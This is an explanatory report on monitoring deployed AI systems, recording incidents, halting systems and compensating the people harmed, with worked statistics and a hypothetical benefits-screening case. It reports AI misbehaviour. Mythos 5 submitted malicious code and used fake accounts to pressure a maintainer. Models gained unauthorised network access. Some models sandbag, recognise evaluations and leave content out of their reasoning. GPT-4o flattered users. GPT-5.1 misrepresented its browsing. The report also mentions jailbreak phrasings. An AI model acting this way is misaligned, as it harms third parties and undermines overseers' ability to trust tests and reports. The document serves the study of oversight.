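# After release: monitoring AI systems, recording incidents, halting deployments and compensating people harmed

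## What happens to an AI system after it is released?

Post-deployment oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means monitoring AI systems in use, recording what goes wrong, halting systems that do harm and compensating the people harmed. It covers chatbots and software agents as well as programs that screen benefit claims, read medical scans or drive cars. Developers now commonly test such systems before release. According to Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, those tests leave gaps because they mostly take place in controlled settings and because the same system can respond differently to the same input on different occasions.

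After an AI system is released, private companies hold most of the knowledge about how it behaves, out of reach of policymakers and the public, according to *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Many of the difficulties of oversight arise because the person who can see a fault often can't do anything about it.

### Models, systems and the people around them

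A model is the trained core of an AI product. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the trained parameters (the numbers set by training) together with the architecture that arranges them. A system is the model plus other components, including an interface that takes inputs and returns outputs. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing, web access and links to other applications (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Many systems also contain filters that block harmful inputs or outputs, and "scaffolding", the software that lets a model plan, use tools and act as an agent. Under recital 97 of the EU's AI Act, a model likewise needs further components, such as a user interface, to count as a system. The European Commission applies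 the same reasoning to agents, which will typically be systems that contain a general-purpose model.

The line between a model and a system is less clear than these definitions suggest. Sun and colleagues screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model", many of which just describe a model as part of a system. The distinction matters because laws give different duties to whoever supplies the model and whoever supplies the system. In a Chinese case that Sun and colleagues describe, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court placed the fault with them rather than with the developer of the underlying model, because components of the application had led the model to produce the material.

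Repairing an AI system can leave a fault in its underlying model. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its model, then let the service return after OpenAI added disclosures. By then, the data may have been embedded in the model itself, where changes to the service could not remove it.

Any AI system involves three roles. The developer builds a model or a system. The deployer uses a system on customers, staff or citizens. An affected person is anyone the system's output affects, whether or not they use the system.

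In a hypothetical case, a laboratory trains a language model, and a software firm uses it to build a fraud-screening system that matches benefit claims against wage records and flags suspicious ones. A city benefits office buys the system and runs it on every claim. The laboratory is the developer of the model, the firm is the developer of the system, and the office is the deployer. Marta, who claims housing benefit and has never heard of the software, is an affected person. The term "user" would not cover her, because the users here are the office's caseworkers.

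### Stages of release

Release is rarely a single event. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, cloud-based, downloadable and fully open. Four situations cover most of what matters for oversight after release, and they differ in what the developer can still see and do.

| Stage | Who can use the system or model | What the developer can see | What the developer can do about a fault |
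|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff | Whatever it chooses to log | Stop the system directly |
| Selected users | Invited customers or testers | Traffic on its own servers, and reports from a known group | Correct the fault, narrow access or end the trial |
| General access, through an app or a programming interface | Anyone who signs up | Traffic on its own servers, in far larger volumes | Add filters and limits, close accounts, move every user to another version |
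| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Nothing of what happens on private copies | Publish a corrected version, which people may or may not adopt |

An AI system is already deployed when its developer uses it internally, even if it hasn't been launched. The developer has the most power over the system at this stage, when outsiders know the least about it. Bengio and colleagues single out internally deployed systems as ones that the public and officials know especially little about. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists, among the work still to do, metrics and infrastructure to alert outside authorities when internal deployments cross regulatory thresholds.

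A developer that releases a system to progressively larger groups has a chance to find malfunctions while few people depend on it. The developer also keeps some control over the model as long as it stays on the developer's own servers. Toby Shevlane calls this arrangement structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises it as offering capabilities only through a controlled interface, which lets the developer enforce its rules of use, monitor use and revoke access. But the developer can see only part of what happens from its servers. If the firm in the invented case reaches the laboratory's model through a programming interface, the laboratory may see a request about wage records and the model's answer, but it does not see the letter that the benefits office sends to Marta.

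Publishing a model's weights, the parameters that make it up, permanently ends this control. Platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which hinders casual misuse. But Bengio and colleagues explain that anyone who has already stored a copy can keep it or host it elsewhere, and can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a closed model. The publisher also cannot guarantee that anybody will install a correction, whereas the host of a closed model can push one to everyone. Companies that have built on the open model inherit its flaws.

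There are still good reasons to publish weights. More researchers can study the model and look for faults, and organisations can run it on their own machines without sending sensitive data to a third party. A benefits office might well prefer that, to protect its claimants' privacy, but the laboratory then couldn't see what its model did with Marta's file.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

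The most widely shared vocabulary for things going wrong comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, begin from the difference between actual and potential harm. They count as an AI incident any event, or chain of events, in which an AI system's development, use or failure causes at least one of these harms, whether directly or indirectly:

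- injury or harm to the health of a person or group, including mental health
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of the same harms. Hazards include near misses, which are events that could have become incidents but did not.

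The definition of an incident is wide. A system that works exactly as its developer intended can still cause one, and financial loss counts, which Perset and Aranda place under harm to property. If the fraud system wrongly flags Marta and her payment stops, that is an incident, even though nobody is hurt and no machine has broken down. If a caseworker spots the error before the payment stops, the flag is a near miss.

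Perset and Aranda also reserve the term "serious AI incident" for graver outcomes, such as death, serious harm to health or property, or a serious violation of human rights, though they allow that smaller incidents can add up to a serious one. A fault that stops one payment probably wouldn't qualify, but the same fault in four thousand claims might, and no single claimant could tell which had happened. The OECD lets each jurisdiction decide what counts as serious, and each law that requires companies to report incidents sets its own threshold.

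### Recourse and redress

Recourse is a way for an affected person to challenge an AI outcome and have it put right, such as a complaint form, an appeal to a human official, an ombudsman or a court. Redress is what the person obtains in the end. A person can have either one without the other. For example, a claimant might win an appeal but never receive the missing money, or might get a refund without appealing because an auditor found the fault.

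The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), a set of recommendations for companies, says remedy should return people, where possible, to the situation they would be in had the harm not occurred. It describes five forms of remedy. Restitution restores what the person had. Compensation pays for losses that can be measured in money. Rehabilitation means medical, psychological, legal or social help. Satisfaction, a legal term, means acknowledgements, apologies and sanctions against those responsible. Guarantees of non-repetition are changes that prevent a recurrence, up to shutting the system down. The guidance also covers an earlier step, which is giving people a clear account of the main factors behind a decision, because without one they have nothing to challenge.

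### One case, from the first error to the new test

These pieces form a cycle of five steps: detecting the problem, recording it, halting the system or the part of it that does harm, repairing the harm to people, and then changing the system and the tests it must pass. Medicine and aviation adopted similar cycles long before AI. Doctors and drug makers report suspected side effects of medicines already on sale, and pilots report near misses, so that regulators can warn others, change the rules or withdraw a product.

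In the benefits case, a clerk at Marta's former employer files her wages twice, the second time under her maiden name. The system's record-matching component counts two jobs. The model receives both entries and produces a fluent summary of undeclared income, and the system flags her claim. Under the office's rules, a flag stops payment until the claimant replies.

Marta is the first to notice a problem, when her rent money does not come. She has no reason to suspect software. The caseworker who takes her call could find the double entry in a few minutes, unless the caseworker trusts the flag, a tendency Bengio and colleagues call "automation bias". The office's managers could detect the fault without hearing from Marta, by counting how many flags are overturned on appeal. This count would be monitoring as Rao and colleagues define it, which includes any type of measurement, from tracking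 and evaluation to plain data collection, once a system is in at least partial working operation. The firm could run the same count only if the office sent it the outcomes of appeals. The laboratory would most likely detect nothing, because its model answered reasonably when given the wrong question.

The office has the first duty to record the incident, because it made the decision and holds Marta's file. A useful entry includes the system's version, the input data, the flag the system raised, the name of the official who acted on it and the resulting loss. The firm needs its own record of the fault, since other cities may have bought the same software. For reports shared outside the organisations involved, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, so that countries can compare their entries. Whether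 the office or the firm must also notify an authority depends on the law where they operate.

Several parties can intervene, each on a different scale. The caseworker can release one payment. The office can suspend the system, which means it stops acting on flags and has staff check claims by hand until certain conditions are met. The firm can roll every customer back to the earlier version of the matching component. The laboratory could withdraw its model, but that would cut off unaffected customers and leave the matching fault in place. An outside authority may also have the power to order a stop.

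Halting a system that checks claims can also cause harm, because checking by hand is slow and other claimants wait longer for their money. This is one reason to plan for a halt in advance. The OECD recommends drawing up a response plan before deployment that sets out which events trigger a correction, who sits on the response team and who may make decisions. It also recommends strict conditions for redeploying a system that has shown it can do harm, including extensive testing and, ideally, the involvement of outsiders.

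Repair for Marta begins with restitution. The office pays her for the weeks it missed and deletes the fraud mark, including any copy it has passed to another agency. It also refunds the late fee her landlord charged and apologises in writing. The office has the first duty to do this because it stopped the payment. The firm's faulty component contributed to the harm, so under the OECD's guidance the firm should also provide a remedy or cooperate in one. A company linked to the harm only through a business partner, which is arguably the laboratory's position, should use its influence on that partner. These are recommendations, and what Marta could enforce depends on national law.

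Other claimants whose employers filed twice have probably lost money too, and some will have given up or paid back sums they never owed. An appeal process covers only people who appeal. To find the others, the office has to search its records, which it can do only if it kept them.

Finally, the firm corrects the matching component and adds double-filed wages to the tests that each new version must pass. Rao and colleagues describe feeding findings back into design and pre-deployment testing as one of the main uses of monitoring. If the fault had been in the model, the firm would have had to either wait for the laboratory to fix it or build a safeguard around it. The office drops the rule that a flag alone stops a payment. This change involves no software and may protect claimants better than the firm's correction does. When the repaired system goes back into use, the office keeps counting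 the flags that are overturned on appeal, because the new test covers only double-filed wages.

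## Why can testing before release not settle whether a system is safe?

In the benefits case, the firm tested for double-filed wages only after they had cost Marta her rent money, because nobody there had imagined such an error. The same difficulty affects the most advanced models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that results in tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world, a problem it calls the "evaluation gap".

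Testing still affects decisions: in 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. But testing can show that a system is dangerous much more easily than it can show that the system is safe. Some failures are too rare to turn up in a test. Real conditions differ from test conditions, outcomes depend partly on what people do, and models can detect when they are being tested. Some effects appear only over long tasks or when many systems interact.

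### Rare failures

Suppose a firm runs *n* independent tests and sees no failure. If the system's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from taking logarithms of both sides, because −ln(0.05) is 2.996 and ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

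If a system passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. At a million requests a day, those results are consistent with 300 failures a day, and also with none. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the firm would need three million tests without a failure. A single failure among them would raise the bound to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of tests.

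If a fault occurs once in 100,000 uses, there is about a 90% chance that 10,000 tests will not reveal it. If the system is then used a million times a day, the fault will occur about ten times a day.

In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, or about one for every 47,000 transcripts. If incidents occurred independently at that rate, 10,000 test runs would have about a four-in-five chance of producing none.

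The scan also missed some transcripts with internet access, and these contained a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Dividing four incidents by 481 million would give a misleadingly low failure rate, because an initial filter for signs of internet access flagged only 9.2 million of the transcripts, and this kind of failure probably could not have happened in most of the others.

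The rule of three has the same weakness, because it assumes the tests are a fair sample of real use. In a different cybersecurity test, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). The models and tasks differed, so the two rates don't show which model is safer. But a failure that seems very rare across one set of transcripts can be common under particular conditions.

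### Conditions of use unlike the tests

Many tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks used to compare models. Some use multiple-choice questions, which a model can answer through shortcuts that wouldn't work elsewhere. Even a well-made benchmark may not measure the quality that matters in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as confirming false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. A developer that relied on those scores would have had no reason to withhold the warmer models.

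Small changes in wording can also get around a model's safety training. Researchers have done this by putting a harmful request in the past tense, or by writing it in a language that was uncommon in the training data. Testers can add both tricks to their next tests, but people will keep inventing others.

Red-teaming, in which people or automated systems attack an AI system to find its faults, is more flexible than a benchmark because the attackers adapt as they learn. But the results depend on who the attackers are, what instructions they have, how many rounds they run and which tools the model can use. For that reason, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns against treating a red team's failure to find a risk as evidence that the risk is low.

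A model's developer also can't test every product that other companies will build with it. In the benefits case, the laboratory could have run thousands of tests on its model's summaries of wage records without finding the fault in the firm's matching component.

Sometimes testers are wrong about the test conditions. In all four incidents that Anthropic found, Claude's instructions stated that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the open internet.

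### People's part in the outcome

Many systems give advice that a person has to understand and act on, and a test of the system alone doesn't measure whether the person can. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this makes when people use large language models (LLMs) to decide what to do about symptoms.

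Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden and very severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, choosing from five options that ranged from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the scenarios, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and assigned them at random to four groups. One group used GPT-4o, one used Llama 3 and one used Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each participant handled up to two scenarios, and the researchers collected 600 responses per group.

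When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. Their choices of action were no better than the control group's, and they were worse at naming conditions. The control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant one.

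The transcripts show where the information was lost. The table gives, for each stage, the share of cases in which at least one relevant condition appeared.

| Model | Model given the full scenario | Model in conversation with a participant | Participant's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

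The first drop happened partly because people left things out. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the first message gave only part of the necessary information. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The second drop happened because participants didn't reliably pick out the good suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and only about a third of these were correct.

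Two common kinds of test would not have predicted these results. The researchers scored the models on 236 questions in the style of medical licensing exams, chosen to match the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% but people using it succeeded less than 20% of the time. The researchers also replaced the human participants with LLMs playing patients. These simulated patients found a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their results varied far less than those of real people. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right action either every time or never. Their success at naming conditions in a scenario was unrelated to that of real people.

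The study is limited because its participants imagined an illness, without the fear or pain of a real one, and used models from 2024. Newer models know more medicine and may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether that would help real users or just widen the difference between a model's results alone and its results with people. Finding out would require repeating the experiment with current models.

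### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a faulty model passing its tests is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter users and agree with them whatever they said. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong.

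The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to give good ratings to answers that agree with them. OpenAI later concluded that the changes together had weakened the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests of safety and of skills such as mathematics and coding, and the results looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their responses with those of other users. Those who received the new version seemed to like it. However, some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the new version on the basis of the favourable results despite the testers'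 concerns, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The chatbot was soon encouraging users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Some users posted conversations in which it praised absurd business ideas or congratulated a person for stopping prescribed medicine. On Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. The next day, OpenAI began restoring the previous version for everyone, which took about 24 hours.

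Running more of the same tests would not have helped. The failure was common, ordinary users saw it within days, and the A/B test had already put the faulty model in front of real people. But the test measured whether they liked the answers, and flattery can improve that score. OpenAI later added tests for sycophancy and said it would treat behavioural problems as reasons to block a release, even when other test results looked good.

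### Models that recognise a test

Test results can be a poor guide to how a model will behave in use if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In experiments, some models have done worse in evaluations than in other contexts, which researchers call "sandbagging". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

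The most recent evidence comes from AISI, a government research organisation that tests leading models before release. In December 2026 it published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* and a technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. The researchers found that many of the properties that help people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

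In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering.

Anthropic's own measure uses tools that read a model's internal activity, and an automated judge scores how far the model's recognition of a test is connected to what it does. Mythos 5.2 received a high score in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critical post on the forum LessWrong, reports these figures.

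The 96% and the 43% measure different things. AISI's figure counts every run in which the model raised the possibility of a test, even if doing so didn't change its behavior. Anthropic's counts transcripts in which the judge linked the model's recognition of a test to a particular choice. Neither shows how much better or worse the model would have behaved if it had believed the situation was real. That is the main complaint of cheema, who argues that Anthropic gives readers almost no estimate of the effect's direction or size.

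A model may behave badly in a test because it believes nothing there is real, although people usually worry about the opposite, that it will behave well in a test and badly afterwards. In AISI's cybersecurity test of July 2026, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated, although one of them had been real in the original incident.

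This belief does not fully explain the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model also attacked frequently in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation. Otherwise, a developer could dismiss almost any bad result by saying the model thought it was in a test.

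Good results are harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in this scenario, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have recognized the test, and a lower attack rate is consistent with both explanations.

Reading a model's reasoning can reveal that it suspects a test only if the model writes that suspicion down. In AISI's experiments, 凤凰网科技 reported, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use. A future model that mentioned tests less often might still recognise them just as often.

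### Long tasks and many interacting systems

Most tests are short, partly because long ones cost more, but small error rates add up over longer tasks. If an agent has a 0.1% chance at each step of making a mistake that it does not correct, it has about a 5% chance of making at least one such mistake in a 50-step test and about a 63% chance in a 1,000-step task. Real agents are less regular, because they catch some of their mistakes, while others lead to further mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading systems still had difficulty recovering from basic errors in longer workflows.

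Long conversations can also change how a model behaves. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. For example, the chatbot might correctly refer a person to a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer that went against its safeguards. A test with one question and one answer would record only the first response.

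Other effects appear only when systems interact. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used pricing programs that reacted to each other. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out the rules from the prices. One program set its price at 0.9983 times its competitor's, just low enough to be cheaper. The other set its price at about 1.27 times the first one's. Either rule would have passed a test against a competitor with a steady price. Together they raised both prices by about 27% in each round, until a textbook on flies was priced at more than $23 million.

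These programs were far simpler than today's AI agents, and the only result was an absurd price. Similar loops can form wherever one system's output becomes another's input. In the invented case, if the benefits office sends Marta's fraud mark to the tax authority, a system there may start investigating her. The benefits system may later count the open investigation as new evidence of fraud. Testing either system alone would not reveal the loop.

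Systems can also fail together without interacting. Many products in healthcare, finance and education depend on a small number of models, so a flaw in one model can affect every product that uses it at the same time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that even models from different developers may share weaknesses, because they seem to process information in similar ways. A company that tests its own product cannot tell how many others would fail at the same time.

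### Could better tests close the gap?

Some experts see the evaluation gap as a problem that better testing can solve. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an essay published on the OECD's AI policy site, calls for tests that suit local languages and uses, a supply of qualified examiners, and different tests for companies that train models and companies that build on them. It also argues that reliable, standardised tests would reduce costs for companies and help new ones enter the market.

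There is good evidence that tests can improve a lot. The study by Bean and colleagues is a better test, and it was not very expensive. Participants were paid £2.25 each, roughly £3,000 in total. A developer could run something similar before launching a medical chatbot, and the researchers recommend that developers and regulators make such tests a foundation for evaluating these systems.

Developers can also build tests from real usage. *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025) describes how OpenAI researchers took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and the old model's final answer, and had a new model write its own. Because the conversations came from real people, they gave the models few signs of a test. The method also exposed a behavior nobody had written a test for. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser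 as a calculator while giving users the impression that it had searched for information.

Replaying incidents is another way to create realistic tests. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the July 2026 attack, which let them vary the circumstances, question the model about its targets and run the same scenario on models from other companies. They found similar problems in several of those models, which a record of the original incident could not have shown.

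These methods narrow the gap between test conditions and real use, and tests built from real conversations also make evaluation awareness less of a problem. They do much less about the other causes. When a conversation is replayed, the new model may ask a question that the old one never asked, but the person is no longer there to reply. Developers can have another model play that person, but in the medical study simulated patients were a poor substitute for real ones. A transcript also ends when the person closes the chat, so it does not show whether they went to hospital.

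Agents are harder to test in this way because they act on things outside the conversation. A developer can't let a model under test send real emails or change real accounts, so it has to build simulated ones. The simulations may give the model a reason to suspect a test, and in the replayed incident Mythos 5 often concluded on invalid grounds that it was being tested.

The rule of three also applies to replayed conversations. A developer with plenty of computing power might replay a million of them, but it then has to find the failures. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 conversations, the million replays will contain about ten examples. An automated judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of good answers will add about 1,000 false alarms, which people will have to sort through.

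Tests built from usage also require a record of usage. A new product has none, and neither does the publisher of a model that people run on their own machines. Even a large company's records only show how people used earlier versions. When the company adds a new tool or attracts a different group of customers, people start to do things that the records do not contain.

The second step of the *Five-step roadmap* is to evaluate systems throughout their lives, not only before release. Bean and colleagues found no significant evidence that chatbots made people overestimate how urgently they needed care, but they recommend monitoring for this as use grows, because even a small shift among millions of users could send many people to emergency departments unnecessarily.

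## How do developers and deployers watch systems in use?

To evaluate a system throughout its life, someone has to record what it does in use. Developers and deployers keep logs, screen them automatically, send some cases to human reviewers and collect reports from users. They use what they find to correct the system and improve its tests.

### Logs and automated screening

A chatbot's log entry usually contains the time, the account, the model version, the user's message and the reply. An agent's log entry also contains each tool the agent used, what it sent to the tool and what the tool returned. Without the model version, staff can't easily tell whether a fault arrived with a recent update.

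In the benefits case, no single log records everything that happened. The laboratory has the request about wage records, the firm has the output of its matching component, and the office has the stopped payment and the appeal. To trace Marta's missing rent money back to the double entry, someone has to join these records, ideally through a shared case number. Rao and colleagues found that practitioners have trouble collecting logs even within one organisation when a system runs across many servers.

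Nobody can read millions of conversations a day, so companies screen them with classifiers. A classifier is a program, often a small language model, that scores how likely a text is to belong to a category, such as instructions for making a weapon. When a score exceeds a threshold chosen by the company, the system may block the reply or queue the conversation for review. A lower threshold catches more harmful conversations but also flags more innocent ones.

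OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets Californian and European rules, lists classifiers, other automated detection, human review and investigations among its monitoring tools after launch. OpenAI expects to rely on this monitoring most for harmful manipulation, such as influence campaigns, because it thinks pre-release tests are less suited to that risk.

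### Why most alerts are false

Two numbers describe how well a classifier works. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations it flags. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful, and its classifier has a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
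|---|---|---|
| Conversations per day | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 95 | about 100,000 |
| Still flagged after a larger model checks them | about 86 | about 1,000 |

The classifier catches nearly all the harmful conversations, but only about one alert in 1,050 is real because harmless conversations are so much more common. If reviewers spent two minutes on each alert, one day's alerts would take more than 3,300 hours, or a day's work for over 400 people. For half of the alerts to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000.

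A company can shorten the queue by having a larger, slower model check only the flagged conversations. The last row of the table assumes that this model recognises 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly keeps 1% of the harmless ones. About one in 13 of the remaining alerts is then harmful, and five people can review the queue in a day. But the company misses about 14 harmful conversations a day instead of 5.

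This calculation also assumes that the larger model wrongly keeps only 1% of the harmless conversations flagged by the classifier. That may be too optimistic, because both models may make the same mistakes. A novelist's dialogue that resembles a real threat closely enough to set off the classifier may set off the larger model too. If the larger model wrongly kept 20% of the harmless conversations, about 20,000 false alarms would remain and only one alert in 235 would be real.

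The 95% sensitivity is also hard to verify. A company can measure it on examples that people have labelled, but new kinds of harm may look different. Checking a random sample of unflagged conversations would reveal little, because only five of the 9.9 million in this example are harmful, and a sample of 10,000 has about a 0.5% chance of including any of them. Planting known test cases among the real conversations is more informative, but it shows only whether the classifier catches the kinds of harm that staff thought to plant.

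### Human review, user reports and corrections

A human reviewer decides whether an alert is real, how serious it is and who should deal with it. These decisions also provide new labelled examples for improving the classifier. But reviewers may not be able to keep up with a fast-growing system, and participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops were unsure how to divide the work between human reviewers and language models acting as judges.

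User reports can reveal faults that classifiers are not trained to detect. The summary of Marta's wages was fluent and polite, so a classifier trained to find harmful text would not have flagged it. OpenAI receives reports through support tickets and public forms, and also learns of possible incidents from its employees, regulators and the press. Staff assess how serious the incident is and investigate its cause, scope and effects. They may also write a retrospective, which records what the company learned and what remains to be done.

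Reports are a poor measure of how common a fault is. Workshop participants said that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy, and the number of complaints can rise just because a company makes its form easier to find. Many affected people also have no form to fill in. Marta doesn't use the benefits system, so she can't click a button beneath its answer. The office would learn of the fault from her only if the person who took her call recorded the problem as a possible software error.

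Once staff understand a fault, they can often change a filter or the model's standing instructions within hours. Retraining takes longer and may introduce new faults, as happened when OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' ratings. The developer should keep some of the failed cases out of training and use them only as tests. Otherwise, the next version may pass because it has learned those cases, while still failing on similar ones.

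### Detecting a rise in errors

Some faults appear as a gradual rise in ordinary mistakes, in which no single case looks alarming. Factories have used control charts to catch such changes since the 1920s, when the engineer Walter Shewhart invented them. A control chart shows how far a daily count can move by chance before someone should investigate.

Suppose the benefits office knows that 2% of its system's decisions are normally wrong, and its staff check a random sample of 1,000 decisions every day. They expect 20 errors a day. The standard deviation, a measure of how much this number varies by chance, is

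√(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 4.4

The usual alarm limit is three standard deviations above the average, which is 20 + 3 × 4.4, or about 33.3, so the office investigates when it finds 34 or more errors. If nothing has changed, chance alone will set off this alarm on about one day in 400.

The chart detects large changes much faster than small ones. If the error rate doubles to 4%, the office has about an 85% chance of an alarm on the first day. If it rises to 3%, an alarm takes four days on average, and at 2.5% it takes about three weeks. A smaller sample would take less work but detect changes more slowly. With 100 decisions a day, even a doubling of the error rate would set off the alarm on only about one day in ten.

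All this depends on somebody knowing the right answer. If a proper check takes five minutes, checking 1,000 decisions takes ten people a full day. The office could wait for appeals instead, but those arrive weeks later and cover only the decisions people contest. Rao and colleagues found that correct answers are often late, expensive or missing in live systems, and that practitioners struggle to choose a baseline and a threshold.

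An average can also hide a serious fault. Suppose 2 claims in 1,000 involve double-filed wages, and an update makes the system get them all wrong. The expected number of errors rises from 20 to about 22, and the chart will almost certainly stay below its limit. To catch the fault, the office would need a separate chart for unusual groups of claims. It could also watch the data going into the system, which it can do without knowing the right answers. If the share of claimants with two jobs suddenly doubles, either the labour market or the wage data has changed.

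### Finding patterns without reading conversations

Classifiers and control charts measure what someone has already decided to look for. In 2024, Anthropic introduced Clio, a tool it built to find out what else people do with its models. Clio uses a language model to describe what each conversation is about, leaving out names and other identifying details. It then groups similar descriptions, gives each group a title and a summary, and arranges the groups under broader themes.

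Anthropic's analysts can explore these themes without opening individual conversations. Clio leaves out groups with too few people, and another automated check screens the summaries for private details. These protections are imperfect because they depend partly on a language model to identify what is private.

Clio can reveal misuse that isn't visible in any one conversation. In 2024, it helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, though no single conversation broke the company's rules. Anthropic has also compared Clio's groups of conversations with its classifiers' alerts to find where the classifiers were wrong, such as when they flagged conversations about fights in role-playing games.

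Clio's developers, like Rao and colleagues, describe a trade-off between privacy and detail. If a group must contain at least 50 people, for example, a problem affecting 30 will not appear. Clio's developers also warn that the tool can't establish what a person intended, that its findings may not apply to other companies' systems, and that chat data doesn't show all of a system's effects on society.

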